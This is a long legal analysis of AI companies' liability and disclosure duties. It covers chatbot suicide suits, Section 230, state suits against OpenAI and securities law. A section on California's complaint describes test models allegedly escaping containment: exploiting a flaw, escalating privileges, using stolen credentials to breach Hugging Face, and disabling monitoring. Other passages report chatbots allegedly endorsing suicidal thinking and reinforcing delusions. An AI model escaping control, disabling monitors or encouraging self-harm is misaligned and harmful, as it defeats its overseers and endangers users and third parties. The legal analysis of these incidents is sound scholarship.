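Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the company never stopped the conversations. The family later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on such conversations before his death.

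The family doesn't need to prove all of this to win. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that one of their claims relies on the consumer-expectations test, under which OpenAI's knowledge is irrelevant.

OpenAI's defense centers on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it. This argument could help OpenAI on causation, but it could also be used as evidence of what the company knew. If ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, the family can ask why OpenAI had not designed it to do something else after the tenth or the fiftieth. However, the referrals were automatic, so they do not show that any employee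 knew about Raine.

On the day Raine's family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post is good evidence of what the company knew in August 2025, but Raine had died four months earlier. His family would need internal records to show that OpenAI had learned of the weakness in time. People harmed after August would find it easier to prove that OpenAI knew, though the company could answer that it had disclosed the problem.

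In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves. The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and concern the model GPT-4o, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is about case management and does not decide whether OpenAI knew of a defect. It could still matter a good deal for evidence, because every plaintiff might be able to use the same internal documents about GPT-4o's testing.

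More families are likely to join. Tech Justice Law expects the judge to add its October 2026 suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If he had no such history, OpenAI will find it harder to blame earlier risk factors, as it has done in *Raine*. But a filter that looks for explicit talk of self-harm may have flagged little in these conversations, which would leave the family with less evidence that the company had notice of the danger to their son.

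Google faces a similar suit over its chatbot. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports an allegation that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

### Is a chatbot a product or speech?

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have generally not treated ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. AI developers want courts to treat chatbots similarly, or at least as services. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

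Conway took a middle position in *Garcia*, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

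Lawyers have read this ruling in different ways. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says it treated the company's language model as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for developers, says whether the model is a product remained an open question. The order supports a reading between these two. Conway called the app a product, but only for some claims, at an early stage, and in a trial court whose rulings don't bind other judges.

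Goldman thinks her distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it writes. The objection is strongest against claims that a chatbot is too flattering or too human. It is weaker against claims about a missing age check or parental alert, which a developer can add without changing the chatbot's answers. Goldman argues, however, that the First Amendment also limits a court's power to require age checks.

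The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Goldman calls this plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. The settlement left the issue unresolved.

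If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, the company's knowledge will matter more, because plaintiffs will lose strict liability and have to rely on negligence. If a court decides that the chatbot's output is fully protected speech, even strong evidence of knowledge might not be enough to hold the company liable. A speaker who knows that their words could lead someone to violence is generally not liable for incitement unless they also intended to produce imminent lawless action.

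Plaintiffs can plead both knowledge of the danger and strict liability. A class action over sexual images made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, alleges that the company knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In a separate suit, the writer Ashley St. Clair alleges that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable.

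### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. When it applies, evidence of what the company knew usually doesn't help the plaintiff. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune from a man's suit over false messages an anonymous user had posted about him, even though he had told AOL about them.

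A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection than AOL had, because its own software writes the answers. The statute does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. A developer can reply that its model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt.

The ruling in *Garcia* did not address Section 230, and Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that many chatbot cases have centered on legal theories that do not depend on it. The closest 2026 ruling on AI output is *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March, in which a federal judge in California considered ads that Meta's generative AI tools had helped produce. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think platforms may lose Section 230's protection for such ads if other courts also treat them as the platform's own creations.

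Rulings on social media point the same way, though less directly. Mondaq's *In Massachusetts Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that the state's highest court decided in April 2026 that Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims about Instagram's design features and its statements about age checks. In June, the judge in the K.G.M. case also rejected a Section 230 defense. A developer whose model writes the harmful text would seem to have a weaker defense than Meta, whose users wrote the posts on its platforms. However, Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* warns that courts may treat language models differently and that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule.

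### When a user harms someone else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's family sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the shooter plan the attack (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

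The law normally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt this rule for psychiatrists in 1991. A chatbot company also has a more distant relationship with its users than a psychiatrist has with a patient.

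The strength of OpenAI's argument that it could not have known also depends on what the widow must prove. With so many users, the company surely knew that some would ask about violence, but that general knowledge would not have identified this man. If she relies on a duty to warn the police or the university, she will probably need evidence that his own messages revealed a threat and that OpenAI detected it, or should have. If she argues instead that a reasonably designed chatbot would have refused to help, general knowledge of the risk could be enough, because the company could have built in the refusal without knowing who would trigger it. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted a broad version of this second argument, holding that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public.

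Another pair of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg's delusions about his mother and that the company had compressed months of safety testing into a week over its safety team's objections. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the state case did not justify dismissing or pausing the federal one (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)), a procedural decision that did not address what OpenAI knew.

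The allegation about rushed testing could matter if the family can prove it. A safety team's objection is evidence that someone raised a concern before release, but the family would need to show what the concern was. A complaint that a week was too short for cybersecurity tests would be weak evidence that the company knew about a risk of delusions.

A court can act more quickly when a plaintiff identifies the user and the person in danger. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep OpenAI from restoring the ChatGPT account of her ex-boyfriend, who had allegedly used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He did not have to decide what OpenAI had known before her complaint, and after receiving it the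 company could hardly deny knowing about the danger she described.

### Knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes

One court has examined the evidence and ruled on an AI company's knowledge. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of a lawsuit, including an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025.

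Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. Cason held that knowing a mistake was possible did not prove negligence, and that it fell far short of proving OpenAI knew the statement about Walters was probably false. The company had worked to reduce errors and repeatedly warned users about them. She also found that the journalist had not believed the output and that Walters had suffered no damages.

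This decision is the clearest judicial support so far for distinguishing knowledge of a general hazard from knowledge of a specific one, and it suggests that disclosing a known weakness can protect a company. But it concerns defamation, where fault relates to a particular false statement. A court deciding whether a chatbot was safe for teenagers could give more weight to a company's knowledge of a general hazard.

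The result might also be different if the company has received a specific complaint. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false statements that its AI systems, including Bard, made about him, and says he had already contacted the company about the problem. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). If Starbuck can show that Google knew which statements were false and let its software repeat them, his evidence of fault will be much stronger than Walters's was.

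### The state suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The complaint alleges that the defendants pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, adds that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

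On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, but each filed in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states say that whistleblowers and others inside the company had given it reason to know of the dangers, and that it kept releasing models without enough testing.

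The states argue that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety. They cite its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings seem to be the strongest evidence. A parent might well rely on one when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT, and a court could compare it with what OpenAI's tests showed about conversations with children. The research pledge has much less to do with whether the chatbot is safe to use today.

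These suits also allege harm from AI agents, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its agents. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Nine state courts are considering similar claims, so OpenAI could win in some and lose in others on much the same evidence.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's suit is about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the models found a previously unknown flaw, gained greater privileges and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

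The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI decided to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

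According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its own models had advanced hacking abilities, behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. The state also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, though it used them in its public models, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

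If OpenAI staff "ignored" the signs, meaning they saw them and did nothing, the company had actual knowledge that its containment had failed. If they "missed" the signs, the state would have to rely on constructive knowledge. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which supports the state's claim that monitoring was poor.

California then compares this record with what OpenAI told the public. The company had said it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading and says OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. "Constant oversight" should be the easiest assurance to test, since OpenAI's logs and staff schedules ought to record who was watching the agents. The assurance of "appropriate safeguards" is vaguer, and people could reasonably disagree about what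 was appropriate.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure would be stronger evidence with dates and details. If 60 of those incidents happened before July, OpenAI had ample reason to doubt its test environment, but if most happened afterward, they would be better evidence of whether the danger continues. Some may have been minor. The state says it cannot tell because OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and has answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted communications.

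California lists several other attacks, on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites two later disclosures by the company. OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed internally had been able to disable monitoring, and it disclosed a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Because both disclosures came after July, they are better evidence of a continuing risk than of what OpenAI knew before the attack.

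The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not claim product liability, which would be awkward to apply because the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released to customers.

California's unfair-competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it and nobody relied on it. What the company knew can still affect the penalty, because judges must consider how willful the misconduct was. OpenAI might argue that its posts about safety research deserve full First Amendment protection because they are part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It held that Nike's statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, which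 the state can punish if it is misleading.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. The state wants an abatement order, which would require OpenAI to remove the danger. The leading California precedent on knowledge is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes or had taken over the obligations of companies that did. The state had to prove that they knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, but it could do so with circumstantial evidence. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. California's case against OpenAI differs because the company allegedly created the danger by its own testing, not by promoting a product. OpenAI could answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards, which leaves less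 to abate.

The state is also seeking civil penalties, an injunction to change how OpenAI operates and, Boone reports, any profits from the allegedly risky practices. The complaint's title does not mention damages for Hugging Face or anyone else.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Techdirt's *Negligence* supports his point about other labs, noting that Anthropic disclosed similar behavior by its own models soon after the Hugging Face attack.

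This defense makes OpenAI's failure look less like unusual carelessness if competitors using reasonable precautions also lost control of their agents. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. A court can also find an industry's common practice negligent, as in the case of the tugboats without radios. Nor does the defense answer the deception claim, because a company that describes its testing as secure is responsible for that description whatever its competitors do.

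Federal hacking law could also create liability, although California's complaint does not name it in its caption. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under that law. Courts still have to decide which person. Much of the statute applies only to intentional access, so a developer that did not know what its agents were doing would have a plausible defense under those provisions, even if it had been careless.

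### Which questions about knowledge have courts decided?

*Walters* is the only case in which the court used evidence to decide a question about what the company knew. The *Garcia* rulings explain what a plaintiff must allege but do not establish that Google knew anything.

| Question | Position so far |
|---|---|
| Does knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes prove fault for one false statement? | No, according to a Georgia trial court in *Walters*, a defamation case |
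| Can research on an earlier model support a claim that Google actually knew of a defect in Character.AI? | Yes, at the pleading stage, according to the judge in *Garcia*; the case then settled |
| Must a plaintiff prove knowledge of a defect under strict liability? | No, according to *Garcia*, though most states require a known or knowable danger for failure to warn |
| Did OpenAI know that its safeguards could fail in long conversations before Adam Raine died? | In dispute; its public acknowledgment came four months after his death |
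| Should OpenAI have known what the Florida State University gunman planned? | Argued in OpenAI's motion to dismiss |
| Did OpenAI know that its safety assurances about ChatGPT were false? | Alleged by Florida and the eight states that sued in October 2026 |
| Did OpenAI know that its test environment could not contain its agents? | Alleged by California |

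## When must a company tell investors about a risk it knows?

US securities law does not create a general duty for a company to tell shareholders every material fact it knows. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that silence, "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading" under the main anti-fraud rule. In August 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected a suit by investors who said Walmart had misled them by not disclosing a federal opioid investigation (Rothauser, *3rd Circ. Backs Walmart In Opioid Securities Disclosure Suit*, 2025).

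An investor therefore has to find a rule that required the company to speak, or a statement that misled because of what the company left out. Most cases about hidden risks involve these four rules:

| Rule | Where it applies | What the company must do | Can silence alone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation S-K, Item 105 | Registration statements and annual reports | Discuss the material factors that make the investment risky | Yes |
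| Regulation S-K, Item 303 | Registration statements, annual and quarterly reports | Describe known trends, events and uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances | Yes |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Registration statements | Avoid material falsehoods and half-truths, and include the material facts that SEC rules require | Yes, if the company left out a required fact |
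| Rule 10b-5(b) | Any purchase or sale of securities, public or private | Avoid material falsehoods and half-truths | No |

### What a filing must contain

Regulation S-K lists what companies must put in their SEC filings. Item 105 requires a company to describe each significant risk under its own heading. The law firm Katten notes that the SEC discourages generic risk factors and makes companies put them at the end. An AI developer would tell investors very little by writing only that new technology involves uncertainty. If damage caused by its agents could materially affect the business, it would have to describe that risk.

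Item 303 covers what management already knows. In *Sodha v. Golubowski*, a Ninth Circuit decision about the online broker Robinhood, Judge Smith (2025) explained that managers who know of a trend, event or uncertainty must ask whether it is likely to occur. If they cannot tell, they must assume that it will and disclose it unless they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. Suppose an AI developer's insurer says it may stop covering damage caused by agents. If managers cannot predict the insurer's decision, they must assume the cover will end and consider how paying for such damage would affect the company's profits.

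Smith added that a company does not have to disclose a change that is too recent for management to have noticed. Constructive knowledge is therefore not enough under Item 303, though it can be enough in a negligence suit.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue over a misleading registration statement. They do not have to prove scienter, or even carelessness, although directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing they investigated reasonably. The company's knowledge can still matter, because a plaintiff who relies on Item 303 must show that management knew of the undisclosed trend or event.

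Plaintiffs must also show that they bought shares issued under the registration statement they challenge. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Section 11* summarizes. This requirement can be hard to meet once employees and early investors are selling their older shares on the same exchange.

A known product fault can lead to a Section 11 claim because repairs and refunds cost money. Skadden's *Inside the Courts* (2025) reports that a court let such claims proceed against Shoals, which makes electrical equipment for solar farms. The judge found that investors had adequately identified material omissions, particularly about warranties.

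### Private sales of shares

Before they go public, AI developers usually raise money by selling shares privately to institutions and wealthy individuals. Section 11 and Regulation S-K generally do not apply to these sales, but Rule 10b-5 does. In 2018, for example, the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do.

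A private AI developer could therefore stay silent about a failed containment test, but it could not tell investors that its containment had passed every test. Large investors often demand written assurances in the purchase contract and can sue for breach if one is false. Employees who receive shares have less bargaining power, but under the SEC's Rule 701, a private company that issues more than $10 million of shares to its staff in a year must give them financial statements and information about the risks.

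### Which facts are material

All these rules cover only material facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had told shareholders before they voted on a sale of its assets. Under its definition, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder casting a vote. The Court also described this as a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. It worried that under a lower threshold, companies afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders in trivia.

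*Basic* extended this definition to people buying and selling shares. Basic Inc., which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. It was in fact talking to Combustion Engineering, which soon agreed to buy it for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable the event is and how large its effect on the company would be. It rejected the rule, used by some courts, that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree on the deal's price and structure. The Court also observed that Basic could have answered "no comment", which counts as silence.

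A danger can be material before anyone has proved it statistically. Matrixx Initiatives made Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70 percent of its sales. Investors alleged that doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that users had begun to sue. Matrixx nevertheless forecast strong growth and called reports of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the company argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to show a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and that investors might too.

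The Court added that complaints alone do not require disclosure, since some users of any popular drug will fall ill for other reasons. Judges must look at the source, content and context of the reports. An AI developer with a billion users will likewise hear about almost every kind of harm, whether or not its product caused it. Ten detailed reports from psychiatrists describing the same pattern would probably count for more than a thousand vague complaints.

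In September 2026 the Third Circuit relied on *Matrixx* to abandon its rule, nearly 30 years old, that information is immaterial if disclosing it has little effect on the share price. The case concerned Ocugen, a small drug company. According to InvestmentNews' *Third Circuit scraps 30-year stock-price test in securities fraud case* (2026), investors alleged that two finance employees had written a 20-page report on "manipulated numbers", and that the company fired its chief financial officer for refusing to sign a quarterly report. Ocugen later said that investors should not rely on 15 quarters of its accounts. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the shares fell from $1.54 to $1.38 the next day but recovered within two trading days.

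The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to consider everything investors knew and did not know when they bought. Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) notes that the court declined to replace the old rule with an equally rigid one that corrected accounts always prove a material error. The ruling could help investors in AI companies, whose share prices may barely react to a safety disclosure that traders do not yet understand. But a small or brief price drop can still make it hard to prove a loss.

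### A ruinous accident and human extinction

No court appears to have applied *Basic* to a catastrophic AI risk. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $200 billion, and its managers think there is a 1 percent chance that an accident in the next year will make the shares worthless. The expected loss is $2 billion. Many lawyers would want to disclose a 20 percent chance of a $500 million fine, where the expected loss is only $100 million.

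Under *Basic*, courts balance an event's probability and magnitude rather than strictly multiplying them, but the accident looks material under either method. The Court quoted an earlier ruling that merger talks can become material sooner for a small company, because a buyout ends the company and is the most important event that can happen to it. A ruinous accident would be worse for shareholders than a buyout, since nobody would pay them for their shares.

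The company could reply that the 1 percent figure is only a guess. That reply would be fair if the figure was one manager's hunch, but weak if it came from repeated tests in which agents escaped their controls. A one-in-100,000 chance of the same accident has an expected cost of $2 million, and a court would probably consider it too remote. *Basic* sets no cutoff between these two probabilities.

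By this arithmetic, a 10 percent chance of human extinction looks even more clearly material, because 10 percent of $200 billion is $20 billion. But the Court was thinking of events that change the value of one company. Shares cannot fall below zero, so a shareholder loses the same amount on them whether the company goes bankrupt or humanity dies out. If a court also counted everything else the shareholder would lose, the loss would be so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance might seem material, and the test would no longer exclude anything.

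It is unclear how an estimated 10 percent chance of extinction would affect an investor's decision to buy shares. If the danger comes from the whole industry, an investor who avoids one developer's shares remains almost as exposed to it. Courts usually assume that a reasonable investor cares about financial returns, and such an investor might ignore a risk that no choice of shares can reduce. Nobody can check the estimate against past extinctions, and two executives at the same company might honestly say 1 percent and 25 percent. A company could also argue that its leaders have discussed the danger in public for years, so it is already part of the total mix of information available to investors.

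The test is more useful for consequences short of extinction. Executives who take a 10 percent estimate seriously may also expect governments to restrict their products, or may plan to hold back models they consider too dangerous. Either would affect revenue, and investors could compare the company with its competitors.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) when a company leaves out something that Item 303 requires. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type. International rules due in 2020 would largely end ships' use of that type, but Macquarie did not discuss how the rules would affect its business. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for high-sulfur fuel oil had declined, and its shares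 fell about 41 percent.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone cannot violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another regulation required the company to speak. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

After the decision, the SEC can still enforce Item 303, and investors can still sue under Section 11 when a registration statement omits required facts. The Court did not decide whether silence could violate other parts of Rule 10b-5. Insider-trading law also requires executives who know of a material danger to either disclose it or not sell their own shares.

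Under *Macquarie*, an AI developer that had never discussed its test environments would face little risk from a 10b-5(b) suit over an agent's escape. The risk would be substantial if it had told investors that it tested agents in isolated environments. General praise for its commitment to safety would probably not support a suit, because courts treat such claims as puffery, promotional talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

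### Warning about something that has already happened

Risk factors usually describe what "may" or "could" go wrong. If it has already gone wrong, the warning can itself be a half-truth.

In March 2018, Google found a software bug that had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, Google+, over about three years. The company's lawyers warned senior executives that disclosing the bug would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned investors in general terms about privacy failures, and its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over those reports, even though Google had fixed the bug. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

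The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, and that no such harm had occurred yet. The court held that the warning could still mislead investors because it presented the misuse as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it without deciding the question.

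Other courts have been more forgiving. Katten cites a 2015 decision in which the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are meant to warn investors about future harm, not to tell them about present problems. But recent appeals rulings have favored investors. In 2025 the Second Circuit let a claim proceed against Peloton, the exercise-bike maker, which had warned that it might have excess inventory when it allegedly had too much already. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit let a similar claim proceed against Funko, a toy company.

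These rulings require a company to disclose a past incident only if it was material. A developer whose agents perform millions of tasks a day will have seen minor versions of most of the risks it describes, and it doesn't have to list every one. Dozens of break-ins by its agents would probably be material.

Disclosing a problem may not be enough if the company hides its size. In February 2026 a New York judge let a claim proceed against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. The company had warned that its newer products earned lower margins but had not said how much lower. By the same reasoning, a developer that disclosed "occasional" escapes by its agents could mislead investors if its logs recorded one every week. Companies do have a legitimate reason to omit some details. Katten quotes a 2024 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company whose product was hacked, in which the judge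 noted that very specific warnings can give attackers information to exploit. A developer could therefore disclose how often its safeguards fail without publishing the prompts that defeat them.

### Opinions about safety

Much of what AI companies say about risk is opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion can create liability under Section 11. Omnicare, the healthcare company from the Sixth Circuit ruling on corporate knowledge, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

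The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. She did not expect companies to report every internal disagreement. If one junior lawyer had doubts but six senior colleagues approved, the company could leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proved right.

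Under this rule, an AI developer could say it believed a model was safe to release even if one engineer disagreed. It would risk liability if it had not tested the model, or if its head of safety had advised against release. Estimates of extinction risk would also be opinions. An executive who sincerely put the chance at 1 percent would not be liable just for being wrong, but one who told investors 1 percent and colleagues 10 percent might be liable if a court considered the difference material.

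The Ninth Circuit recently applied *Omnicare* to a real-estate promoter named Cardone, who had projected returns for investors. The suit was under Section 12(a)(2), which covers misleading statements in public offerings and, like Section 11, does not require intent to defraud. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Addresses the Scope of Section 12(a)(2) Liability*, Cardone removed the projections after the SEC questioned them but did not tell investors why. The court found this enough to support a claim that he had not believed the figures and had no reasonable basis for them.

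### Forecasts in a first share sale

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and includes meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Either is enough, so a company with good warnings may escape liability even for a forecast it did not believe. The safe harbor does not cover statements about present facts, and in *Funko* the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to warnings that implied a problem had not yet happened.

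The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, the first sale of a company's shares to the public. A developer therefore cannot use it to defend a forecast, made in the registration statement for its offering, that better safeguards will keep incidents rare. The developer can still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older court-made doctrine under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. Katten stresses that the warnings must relate to the risk in question. In April 2026 a New York judge accepted warnings by MongoDB, a database company, because the company had named the product whose sales might slow and given reasons.

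### The Robinhood case

On November 13, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Robinhood's appeal of Smith's ruling. Its decision should clarify when Section 11 requires a company to disclose recent bad news.

Robinhood went public in July 2021, after a boom in trading of GameStop shares and the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. Its registration statement included full results for the first quarter but only estimates for the second, which had just ended. Cryptocurrency trading on its platform had fallen 76 percent between May and June. Robinhood did not give that figure, but it said that trading had returned to more normal levels late in the second quarter and that it expected lower revenue in the third quarter. Its shares fell about 10 percent when it reported its results for that quarter in October.

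The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit under a First Circuit test that requires a company to disclose results from an unfinished quarter only if they are an "extreme departure" from what investors could expect. The Ninth Circuit rejected this test as too vague. It held that a company must disclose a material event that happened after the period it described. Smith found it hard to imagine a material change that would not make the earlier figures misleading.

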